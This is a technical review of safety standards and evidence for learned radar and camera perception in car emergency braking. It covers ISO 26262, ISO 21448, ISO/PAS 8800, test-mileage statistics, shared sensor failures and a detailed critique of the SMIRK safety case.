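The responses so far depend on the confidence values being at least somewhat reliable. Learned components can be confidently wrong, as Patel and colleagues showed for radar classifiers, so some designs add a supervisor. *Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems* (Jain, SAE, 2026) evaluates a design that combines AI-based radar perception with deterministic supervision, meaning fixed rules that always give the same output for the same input. The design also uses confidence gating, which blocks the network's output when its confidence is too low.

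Jain compared a conventional radar pipeline with an AI-enhanced one in the driving simulator CARLA, in normal and degraded conditions. In degraded conditions, the AI version had better recall and a better F1 score, but moderately more false positives. F1 can improve even when false positives increase. For example, if a conventional pipeline found 70 of 100 objects and reported 5 false ones, while a network found 85 and reported 12 false ones, F1 would rise from 80% to 86% although the false positives more than doubled. The first pipeline might well be better for a braking function, which is why the supervisor matters more than the F1 score.

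Much depends on how the two channels are combined. Suppose the network misses 5% of pedestrians and the fixed rules miss 15%.

| Arrangement | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, if 4% of pedestrians are undetectable for both |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either channel detects a pedestrian | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Brake only if both do | 19% | 16% |

Braking when either channel responds looks excellent if their errors are independent, but both channels work from the same radar signal. If a pedestrian's echo has merged with a truck's, neither channel can detect the pedestrian, so the second column is closer to the truth. Braking on either response also adds together the false alarms of both channels. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but then a miss by either channel prevents braking. A sensible compromise, using the thresholds above, is to let the network alone trigger gentle slowing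 but require agreement or strong evidence from another sensor for hard braking.

The simulation is weak evidence for crowded or cluttered roads. CARLA's built-in radar follows straight rays to the objects in view, so it doesn't produce the ghosts that reflections cause unless a researcher adds them. Precision, recall and F1 are based on object counts and don't measure whether a car would have braked in time or braked needlessly. Jain describes the findings as preliminary and limited to simulation.

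### Warnings that come too often, too late or for one object at a time

A self-check that works well for one track can raise too many false alarms to be usable when there are many. The alarm described above, which requires four excessive frames out of twenty, goes off by chance in 1.6% of two-second windows. With 30 healthy tracks, the probability of at least one false alarm in a given window is 38%. If each alarm slowed the car, this would happen every few seconds in city traffic. If each one turned on a dashboard light, the driver would soon ignore it.

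Stricter limits reduce false alarms but delay the real ones, and a shorter window has the opposite effect:

| Rule | False alarms per window, healthy filter | Alarms per window, differences doubled | Average delay at ten frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 frames | 2.3% | 78% | 0.4 s |
| 4 of 20 frames | 1.6% | 99.7% | 0.8 s |

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds. That delay is acceptable if the vehicle only needs to slow down, but it is a serious problem if the vehicle needs emergency braking. In the Tempe and Philadelphia crashes, the warnings came only in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

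Confidence values for individual objects can miss a problem that affects the whole scene. In a tunnel, every track may look slightly doubtful while none triggers its own alarm. Pooling the tracks partly solves this. With 30 tracks, a healthy filter has five or more values over the limit in a single frame only 1.6% of the time. If reflections double all the differences, about 14 tracks exceed the limit at once, and the alarm is practically certain in the first frame. One frame of 30 tracks can thus replace twenty frames of a single track. The calculation assumes that the tracks' errors are independent. A mistake in the car's own measured turning rate would shift all tracks together and also set off the alarm, even though the scene itself is easy.

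Pooling cannot help with objects that have no track. A pedestrian hidden in a truck's echo has no row in the object list, so there is no existence probability to lower and no position error to widen. ISO 23150 has two ways a radar could report this kind of uncertainty. The sensor performance report can mark part of the field of view as impaired, and the free-space interface in Part 2 can report the areas the radar has found to be empty. A planner that drives only into reported free space treats the area beside the truck as unknown, while one that relies on the object list alone treats it as empty.

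## ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800: what the standards ask of a learned radar component

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to how well a radar has to work: ISO 26262 on functional safety, ISO 21448 on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and ISO/PAS 8800 on components that use AI. Another ISO standard, ISO 23150, sets no performance level for radar.

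This section uses the invented example of a supplier that builds a radar tracker for cars in dense city traffic. A trained network turns each frame's detections into tracks with existence probabilities. The host, an emergency braking function, brakes hard when the existence probability of a track in the car's path passes a threshold. The driver remains responsible for driving. The tracker can cause harm by making the car miss a pedestrian it should brake for, or brake when there is no obstacle and another car is close behind.

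### ISO 26262: faults, and a rating for each hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (injuries people may not survive), exposure from E1 (the car is very rarely in a situation where the fault matters) to E4 (it often is), and controllability from C1 (people can easily prevent the harm) to C3 (they mostly cannot). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower is rated QM (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

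| Hazard in the example | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless emergency braking with a car close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | ASIL C |
| No braking for a pedestrian | S3 | E2 | C1 | QM |

Other engineers might choose slightly different classes. The second hazard is deadlier, but it gets the lower rating because the engineers expect the driver to brake.

The supplier then has to find and contain faults, such as a dead receiving antenna or corrupted memory, and the rating determines how much effort this requires. ISO 26262 also covers software tools, later changes to the product, and the division of work between supplier and carmaker.

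Some of its software rules fit a neural network badly, as *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains. An engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but cannot trace an individual network weight this way. Test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, also means little. A network's program is a long series of multiplications with almost no branches, so a single random input can run nearly all of it.

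ISO 26262 does not cover a tracker that runs without any fault but merges a pedestrian with a lorry. The draft of the eighth part of the new edition now in preparation, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope. The 12-week ballot on that draft opened on 14 October 2026.

### ISO 21448: from hazard to triggering condition

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) applies from that point. It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which can be insufficiencies of specification or performance. Uber's software had an insufficient specification because it did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A radar that cannot separate two people has a performance insufficiency.

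Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, who work at Bosch, set out the chain of cause and effect. In the example, it could run like this:

1. The network has a functional insufficiency because its training data contained few pedestrians beside large vehicles.
2. A pedestrian steps out from beside a delivery lorry, at the same distance from the radar as the lorry's rear. This is the triggering condition.
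3. The tracker reports one stationary lorry and no pedestrian, which is an output insufficiency.
4. The car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour.

Abrecht and colleagues point out that different triggering conditions can cause the same wrong output and need different remedies. The tracker could also miss the pedestrian because a van blocks the view, or because a filter for stationary echoes removes someone standing still. More training data might help with the lorry but cannot help with the van. A list of missed pedestrians is therefore of limited use until someone works out why the tracker missed each one.

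Training alone cannot solve the problem of a weak echo beside a strong one, because the radar itself may miss the weak echo. Brühl and colleagues write that a pedestrian's radar cross section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar, may be 0.01 square metres, a thousandth or less of a truck's. They conclude that a radar will not find every pedestrian even if the software keeps every point the radar delivers. Keeping more points may also make the car detect so many false obstacles in a crowded street that it stops moving.

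ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether the car behaves safely in them:

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known | One pedestrian crosses an empty street | A pedestrian steps out from beside a lorry |
| Unknown | Ordinary streets that nobody has recorded | A combination of reflections and people that nobody has thought of |

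Testing moves scenarios from the bottom row (unknown) to the top row (known), and a repair or a restriction moves them from the right column (hazardous) to the left (not hazardous). Developers can repair or restrict only what they know about. For the unknown hazardous scenarios in the bottom right cell, clause 11 of the standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to keep monitoring the cars in use, because the risk estimate may be wrong and the streets change. BlueCruise's behaviour towards stopped vehicles was a known hazard, in the top right cell, and Ford left it unresolved and relied on the driver.

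### How safe is safe enough

ISO 21448 leaves the developer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for doing so. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A positive risk balance means the system prevents more harm than it causes. ALARP means reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. MEM, minimal endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

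The principles can lead to different answers for one system. Emergency braking that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one has an excellent risk balance, but a developer who could prevent that one at little cost would still fail under ALARP. Matching a human driver may also be a low bar, since Thomas and Conrad report that train drivers could avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.

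A limit on injuries has to be converted into a limit on the tracker's errors. Suppose the carmaker accepts one injury from needless emergency braking per 100 million hours of driving. Most needless braking injures nobody, and the share that causes injuries depends on the traffic.

| | Mixed traffic | Dense city traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Another car is close behind | 10% | 50% |
| Its driver cannot stop in time | 10% | 10% |
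| The collision injures someone | 10% | 10% |
| Needless braking that injures someone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Needless braking the carmaker can accept | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 500,000 hours |

Dense traffic tightens the limit by a factor of five, and it also produces more of the ghosts and clutter that cause false alarms.

The same calculation applies to missed pedestrians. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10 million hours, and a pedestrian steps out from beside a lorry in front of an inattentive driver once in 10,000 hours. The tracker can then miss at most one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. If ten triggering conditions of similar frequency share the limit equally, it can miss at most one in 10,000.

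### Why a QM rating does not end the analysis

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that engineers should not leave AI components rated QM out of safety analysis, as they often do with QM components. Under ISO 21448, developers have to assess the remaining risk whenever both severity and controllability are above zero. They don't consider exposure in this first decision, although it lowers many ratings to QM under ISO 26262. The missed pedestrian in the example is QM under ISO 26262, but its S3 and C1 ratings mean it needs analysis under ISO 21448.

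Their own example is a hands-off motorway driving system that uses a network to recognise whether the car is on a motorway. If the network mistakes a parallel road for the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving on a road the system cannot handle. The hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6, so it is classed as QM, on the reasoning that the driver is responsible. Abbaspour and colleagues reply that a driver may not know the conditions for using the system.

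The example is hypothetical, and it assumes without calculation that the risk is too high. But the reasoning is sound, and people have died in crashes involving BlueCruise in which the system had not malfunctioned and the driver was responsible. The rule does not cover every network in the car. Errors by a network that suggests music would cause negligible harm, so its analysis ends there.

They suggest a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres, or one per 10,000 hours at 100 km/h, but their requirement for the network allows one wrong classification every ten hours. The driver and the other safeguards must therefore catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, and a developer would also need evidence that they do.

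### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for a learned component

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) builds on both standards. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. It deals mainly with machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York, shows what following it involves in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. The example is a camera network that detects stop signs, and its numbers do not come from the specification.

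Developers start by turning the car's safety requirements into requirements for the network. One of Hawkins's requires the network to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or 58 frames at ten per second, so missing three of them does no harm. However, a network that finds 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none also reaches 95%. A radar tracker could meet a similar requirement while missing every pedestrian beside a lorry, if such pedestrians are rare. The requirement, like the test results, should therefore count encounters rather than frames and be split by crowding.

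Hawkins's limit on false detections is 1% of frames, or 360 an hour at ten frames per second. If the host waits for three consecutive detections before acting, and errors are independent, it will act on a false detection about once every 28 hours, far more often than the once in 500,000 hours of the braking example. Reflections that last for many frames would raise the rate further.

**Data.** Developers have to analyse their data sets for gaps that could make the system unsafe, and link each data requirement to a safety requirement. Hawkins sorts the data requirements into four kinds:

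- *Relevance:* the data should resemble what the car's own sensor delivers. Hawkins accepts images from a different camera because its resolution and performance are comparable. A radar supplier would find this harder to argue, since antenna layout and thresholds change the points.
- *Accuracy:* labels must cover a whole sign even when something hides part of it. For radar, somebody has to label the pedestrian who returned no detection at all, which takes a lidar or a camera.
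- *Balance:* rare but dangerous cases need enough samples for training. The final test data should not be balanced in the same way.
- *Completeness:* the data should include every viable combination of the listed conditions.

Completeness is the hardest property to achieve in a data set. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are about 74,000 cases for 52,000 images, although not all the combinations are possible. The example fills gaps with synthetic images, including rain produced by generative AI. Synthesizing radar data for crowds is risky because overlaying recorded radar points, as Kraus and colleagues did, leaves out merged echoes. Adding the raw signals together before the detection threshold is applied would reproduce the merging, but not the way people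 block one another from the radar. Real recordings are scarce, and in 2024 Brühl and colleagues found no radar data set devoted to safety-critical scenes.

**Training.** Developers must justify their choice of method, evaluate the trained network on data kept apart from the training data, and examine how the car's computer differs from the development computer. For example, if a supplier rounds a tracker's weights to fit a small chip, the tracker needs testing on that chip. The developers Hawkins describes train many candidate networks and pick the one with the best compromise between misses and false detections. For a radar, the best compromise depends on the host vehicle.

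For verification, developers must set a pass criterion for every test and test the network both alone and inside the larger system. In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the network assemble the final test data, with extra images at the extremes and in difficult combinations, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in low light. They also add haze in steps until the network falls below its required score, which happens at about half the maximum haze.

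A radar supplier could do the same with crowding, by moving two pedestrians closer together or adding clutter until the tracker fails. Knowing where it fails is useful because the specification requires developers to tell the rest of the project when a network meets its requirements in only part of its input space. The braking team could then limit the car's speed in crowded streets or add a sensor.

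Developers must monitor the system after release, have a process for responding to unacceptable risks, and reapprove any modified network before cars use it. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of in-car monitoring in which the system alerts the driver and slows down within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80. That would help little with a tracker that is overconfident in crowded scenes. A better signal might be the driver braking hard when the tracker has no object in the car's path, since the braking supplies the missing label.

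### Thirty million hours

Developers still need evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. If hazardous failures occur at random with a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a limit of one failure in ten million hours, T is 30 million hours without a single one. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need about ten years. Each failure along the way makes the test longer:

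| Failures during the test | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |

A system that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail such a test. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. The supplier will probably also retrain the network several times during the test, and hours driven with an old version are weak evidence for a new one.

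Where the hours are driven also matters. Suppose 1% of the 30 million hours are in crowded streets, and the tracker fails only there. The test then covers 300,000 crowded hours and supports a limit of one failure per 100,000 crowded hours. A taxi that spends half its time in crowds could have a failure every 200,000 hours, fifty times the limit that the test seemed to support.

Staging triggering conditions reduces the driving needed to test a tracker. The tracker in the example is allowed to miss one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out from beside a lorry, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Such an encounter occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, so collecting 3,000 on the road would take 30 million hours. Staging them with dummies on a test track takes weeks. However, the reduction applies only to known triggering conditions and depends on the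 estimate of how often they occur on the road.

### Two sensors that fail together

Adding a second sensor seems to reduce the testing needed. Suppose a radar and a camera each fail in one hour out of every 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). A developer could check each sensor in 30,000 hours, whereas testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

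This works only if the sensors fail independently. If 1% of each sensor's failures also affect the other, the two fail together once in 10,000 × 100 = one million hours, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. Nearly all joint failures then have a shared cause, so improving either sensor does little unless it reduces the shared failures.

Crowds produce shared failures even if neither sensor has any effect on the other. Suppose 1% of driving hours are crowded, and both sensors find those hours harder:

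| Share of each sensor's failures in crowded hours | Chance that a sensor fails in a crowded hour | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (crowds are no harder) | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 100 million hours |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | Once in 4 million hours |
| 90% | 1 in 111 | Once in 1.2 million hours |

Each sensor still fails once in 10,000 hours overall, and within the crowded hours their failures are independent. The failures coincide because both sensors fail at the same difficult times. Abrecht and colleagues similarly note that different sensors deliver different data but often share driving conditions.

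Crowded streets also create direct common causes of failure for the radar and the camera. A van can hide a pedestrian from both. If developers trained both networks on recordings from the same few cities, the training data for both may lack the same kinds of crowd. Hawkins notes that the car's object database has a finite capacity, so the software has to merge or discard objects. On a crowded street, it could discard a pedestrian whom both sensors had detected.

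Two radars can also produce the same false alarm. Brühl and colleagues write that a radar point is much less likely to be false if a second radar detects something in the same area one cycle later. That holds for noise, but an object's mirror image in a flat wall appears in the same place from any viewpoint, so a second radar on the car could wrongly confirm the ghost.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of failures are shared, a developer needs to observe about 300 failures, none of them shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours, as long as testing the pair directly for a rate of one joint failure in a million hours. Testing goes faster in conditions where sensors fail often. In the middle row of the table, a crowded hour is fifty times as likely to contain a failure as an average hour.

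### Reliability without ground truth

Counting sensor failures normally means comparing the sensors' output with hand-labelled positions, which nobody can do for millions of hours of data. Berk et al. have therefore studied how to estimate sensor reliability without ground truth, using the redundancy among the sensors.

Three sensors are enough to show the principle. Suppose each one reports whether an object is present, and misses and false alarms are equally likely. Let a₁₂ be the share of cases in which sensors 1 and 2 agree, minus the share in which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the error rate e₁ of the first sensor follows from

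(1 − 2e₁)² = a₁₂ × a₁₃ / a₂₃

For example, a radar and a camera might agree in 86% of cases, the radar and a lidar in 88.4%, and the camera and the lidar in 93.2%. The three values of a are then 0.72, 0.768 and 0.864, so (1 − 2e₁)² is 0.64 and the radar's error rate is 10%. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 5% for the camera and 2% for the lidar.

If all three sensors are wrong together in a further 3% of cases, such as pedestrians hidden behind vans, the lidar's true error rate rises to 4.9%, but the estimate stays at 1.9% because sensors that are wrong together still agree. The method could therefore monitor the sensors' separate errors across a whole fleet with little labelling, but its main assumption is least likely to hold on crowded streets. Developers would still need some labelled data from crowded scenes to estimate the shared errors.

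### Standards still in preparation

ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and a second edition is in preparation. A full series of standards is due to cover the same subject as ISO/PAS 8800. ISO registered the first two parts in October 2026, one on definitions and one on general requirements, titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. According to the German standards body DIN, work on a separate technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases began in June 2026.

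ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), has an annex on AI. It applies to cars that drive themselves, whether a user must take over on request (level 3) or not (level 4), so it does not cover the emergency braking in the example. ISO already lists it for revision.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI and functional safety in all industries. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional functions, such as a supervisor, that keep an AI system safe. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The published document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024 that describes methods and risk factors.

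Aviation has taken longer to publish its guidance. Thomas and Conrad report that ED-324, also called ARP6983, a process standard for certifying aircraft products that use AI, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025. Existing aviation software rules require developers to trace code to requirements and measure test coverage, both of which work poorly for networks. One proposed alternative, the overarching properties, asks developers to argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the product delivers it, and that anything else the product does is harmless. The third claim is the difficult one for a network, since nobody can list everything it has learned.

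Radar lacks an agreed test method as well. IEEE's *Standard for Automotive Radar Performance Metrics and Testing Methods*, project P3116, is meant to cover range and resolution, interference between radars, and the ability to separate several targets moving along different paths. In May 2025 an IEEE committee recommended extending the project to the end of 2027. SAE International's *Active Safety System Sensors* (2026) describes how sensors work and what to expect of them, but not how to test them. Lidar is slightly further along, with a draft ISO test method that covers accuracy, resolution and object detection. Until P3116 is finished, a carmaker comparing two suppliers' radars in crowded scenes has to write its own test.

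## SMIRK: a published safety case for a learned braking component

Standards describe the evidence a developer should collect, but the developer still has to argue that it is enough. A safety case sets out that argument by making a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting, breaking it into smaller claims, and supporting each with evidence. Complete public examples for learned car components are rare. One covers SMIRK, a demonstrator of pedestrian emergency braking that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the entire case, with the software and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They come from RISE, a Swedish research institute, and several engineering firms.

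SMIRK uses a conventional radar, and its learned parts work on camera images. The safety case is useful here as a worked example of a method, and because it barely examines the radar that the learned parts depend on.

### What the radar, the camera network and the rejection step do

The simulated radar detects and tracks objects. SMIRK uses their relative speeds to calculate the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep moving as they are. If that time is less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf detection network with about 7.5 million parameters, which determines whether the object is a pedestrian.

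If SMIRK classifies the object as a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether it resembles the training data. SMIRK rejects the object if the reconstruction error is above 0.004. It uses this check only for objects at least 10 metres away, because the autoencoder could not distinguish cylinders from people at closer range. A few hand-written rules then reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes, the car brakes at full force.

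Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object permanently and leaves the braking to the driver. It has no display or sound, so the driver never learns of the rejection. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, by contrast, a rejected image can put the whole vehicle into a safe state.

### The argument in six stages

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues first set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages and prescribes 34 documents. Each stage ends in an argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a claim branches into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The diagram also shows the assumptions and setting on which a claim depends.

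| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | One requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The learned component meets the safety requirements assigned to it in its operating domain | System description, hazard workshop | SYS-SAF-REQ1: brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements correctly express those of the system | Formal inspection by the project partners | SYS-ML-REQ2: reject input that does not resemble the training data |
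| 3. Data | The data are sufficient for training and testing | Generation scripts, automated checks, a second inspection | DAT-REL-REQ5: an image with pedestrians contains exactly one |
| 4. Training | The development of the network was sufficient | Development log, 139,526 internal test images | SYS-PER-REQ3: false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data it has never seen | 208,884 images, tested by a different company | SYS-PER-REQ2: at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres |
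| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold inside the car | 76 simulated runs, log of known errors | SYS-PER-REQ6: at least 10 images per second |

The operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre limit in several requirements.

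The hazard workshop rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than needless braking, but easier to control. The numerical limits have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues adapted most of their requirements from earlier work on pedestrian crossings by Gauerhof et al., and took the 93% accuracy limit (SYS-PER-REQ1) from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that this limit was achievable and worked in their tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injuries. Hawkins instead starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.

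Scripts generated the data by moving eight human figures through 616 scenarios each and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, through 20 each. The team trained the model on three of the human figures, used two for internal tests and kept three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Verification was more informative because the model had not been trained on those figures.

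### What the rejection step cost

On the internal test images, the network alone produced false detections in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, four times the limit. The rejection step cut this to 0.012% and raised the number of missed pedestrians only from 173 to 193.

On the verification images, the step again brought false detections below the limit, from 0.21% to 0.015%. It removed 307 false detections but caused 2,762 additional misses. The table gives the share of images in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian, calculated from the published counts.

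| Verification images | Network alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Woman, all distances | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker, all distances | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child, all distances | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Person cut off by the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

The construction worker is the main problem. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. The child's figures look worst, but nearly all of those misses were more than 80 metres away, outside the distance the requirements cover.

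All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres, where each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images. SMIRK therefore missed the construction worker in more than 8% of those images, above the 7% limit. The published case still passes because the limit applies to the average of all three figures. Borg and colleagues checked the child separately as the most troublesome group and found that the requirements held, but they did not check the construction worker separately. This is a serious gap in a system for country roads, where a person standing in the lane may well be a road worker.

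SYS-PER-REQ4 also passed only because its test was less strict than the written requirement. Under the requirement, the network must miss the pedestrian at most once in 99% of five-image sequences. The test threshold was 97%, and the result with rejection was 97.7%.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in none of the 13 with basic shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the pedestrian scenarios. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. These collisions do not count as failures, because SYS-SAF-REQ1 only requires the car to start braking. Borg and colleagues then repeated every scenario with small random changes, and these runs passed too.

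So few runs could easily miss the problem with the construction worker, who appears in four scenarios and their four variations. If SMIRK rejected him 8% of the time, independently in each run, it would still pass all eight runs about half the time.

### What would break in a crowded street

The requirements for the network apply only after the radar has reported an object less than four seconds away. If the radar misses a pedestrian or merges one with a parked lorry, the network does not have to detect that pedestrian, and the radar's error does not affect the network's test results. With a radar that missed as many objects as Cheng and Cao's did at a busy intersection, SMIRK could brake for at most 68% of objects, even with a perfect camera network. The safety case sets no limit on how many objects the radar may miss.

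With only one object in the scene, a pedestrian in the image must be the object the radar is tracking. With several, SMIRK would have to match each person in the image to the right track. A mistake could make SMIRK apply its rejection of a litter bin to a pedestrian beside the bin and then ignore that pedestrian permanently.

SMIRK's data contains no other objects that could hide the pedestrian. The only partly hidden people are those cut off by the edge of the image, who appear in 0.5% of the verification images. If a third of the people in a busy street were as hard to detect as these, missed detections among them would alone exceed the 7% limit.

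The camera gives SMIRK some protection against ghost objects from radar reflections. If a ghost appears in the car's path on an empty road, the network detects no pedestrian and the car does not brake. In a crowd, a real person is nearly always in view, so this protection again depends on correct matching. Borg and colleagues use "ghost braking" for a different error, in which the network misclassifies another object as a pedestrian.

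The assumption that pedestrians keep moving at the same velocity would also fail. Someone walking towards the kerb is on a collision course until they stop, and SMIRK brakes fully four seconds before the predicted collision. At 70 km/h the car is then 78 metres away, but braking at 7 metres per second squared it needs only about 27 metres to stop. On a shopping street, SMIRK would brake for many people who were only walking to the kerb to wait.

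A safety case for a crowded domain would therefore need additional requirements and test data along these lines:

| Condition | New requirement | Data to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Several people | Match each person in the image to the right radar track | Groups, sorted by spacing relative to the radar's resolution |
| Occlusion | Limit on missed encounters with partly hidden people | People behind vehicles and behind each other, sorted by how much is visible |
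| Merged echoes | Distance by which the radar must report a person beside a large vehicle | People next to lorries, at the same distance and speed |
| Ghosts | No braking for a radar object without a match in the image | Walls and guardrails, with real pedestrians elsewhere in view |
| Waiting at the kerb | No full braking while the person can still stop and the car can still brake later | People who walk to the kerb and stop |
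| Unfamiliar appearance | Limit on wrongly rejected people, for each group separately | Work clothes, umbrellas, prams, wheelchairs |

SMIRK's way of covering its domain would not scale to scenes with more than one person. If two people each go through the 616 scenarios independently, there are about 380,000 combinations for a single pair of human figures. At the current size per scenario, the images would take up roughly 14 terabytes, compared with 185 gigabytes for the whole existing data set.

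Choosing test drives by pairs of conditions has a similar weakness. The 25 pedestrian scenarios, drawn from 2,430 possible combinations, include every pair of conditions at least once, such as a child and a fast car. This method can miss combinations of three, including the hardest one for radar, in which people are close together, at the same distance and moving at the same speed.

### What the team learned

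Borg and colleagues conclude that even a minimal domain leads to a large safety case. They found AMLAS and ISO 21448 compatible, and could apply both after an initial prototype without losing the earlier work. Several of their other lessons concern the evidence itself:

- **Simulated data contain few surprises.** Nothing appears in the scene unless a script puts it there, so the network trains on very few things that are not pedestrians. It learned to tell people from basic shapes only after the team added images of cylinders.
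- **Detection scores are easy to misread.** A detection counts as false if its box overlaps the true one by less than half of their combined area, so a correctly spotted pedestrian can count as a false detection. The team had to train its own members to read the scores.
- **Choosing the best network is a safety decision.** The score that picks the winner fixes the compromise between kinds of error. The team used a single simple score because it was easier to explain.
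- **The rejection step depends on what it receives.** With the whole image as input, the background drowned out the unfamiliar object. Cropping the image to the object and stretching it to a standard shape worked best.
- **Radar realism matters.** All pedestrians had the same simulated radar signature, and every basic shape had that of a simple sphere. The team accepts that the drives might have gone differently with better signatures.

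The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them liable, so the publication largely hides who did what. Borg and colleagues accept this as a threat to its validity. According to the code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, the case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces and assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262. The repository also forbids use in real vehicles.

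### Safety cases since SMIRK

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues have since published a journal version of AMLAS, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), which uses a road-sign detector as its example. It focuses mainly on networks that developers train on labelled data before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to networks that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and unsafe zones.

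Other work aims to make the safety argument easier to challenge or update. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, which includes counterarguments, called defeaters, in the safety case. For SMIRK, a defeater might have been that an average hides poor detection of one group, and answering it would have meant checking how well SMIRK detected the construction worker. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) converts the argument for a learned object detector in automated valet parking into a form that lets software compute confidence values, linked to evidence from operation. This would help when a network's surroundings change after release.

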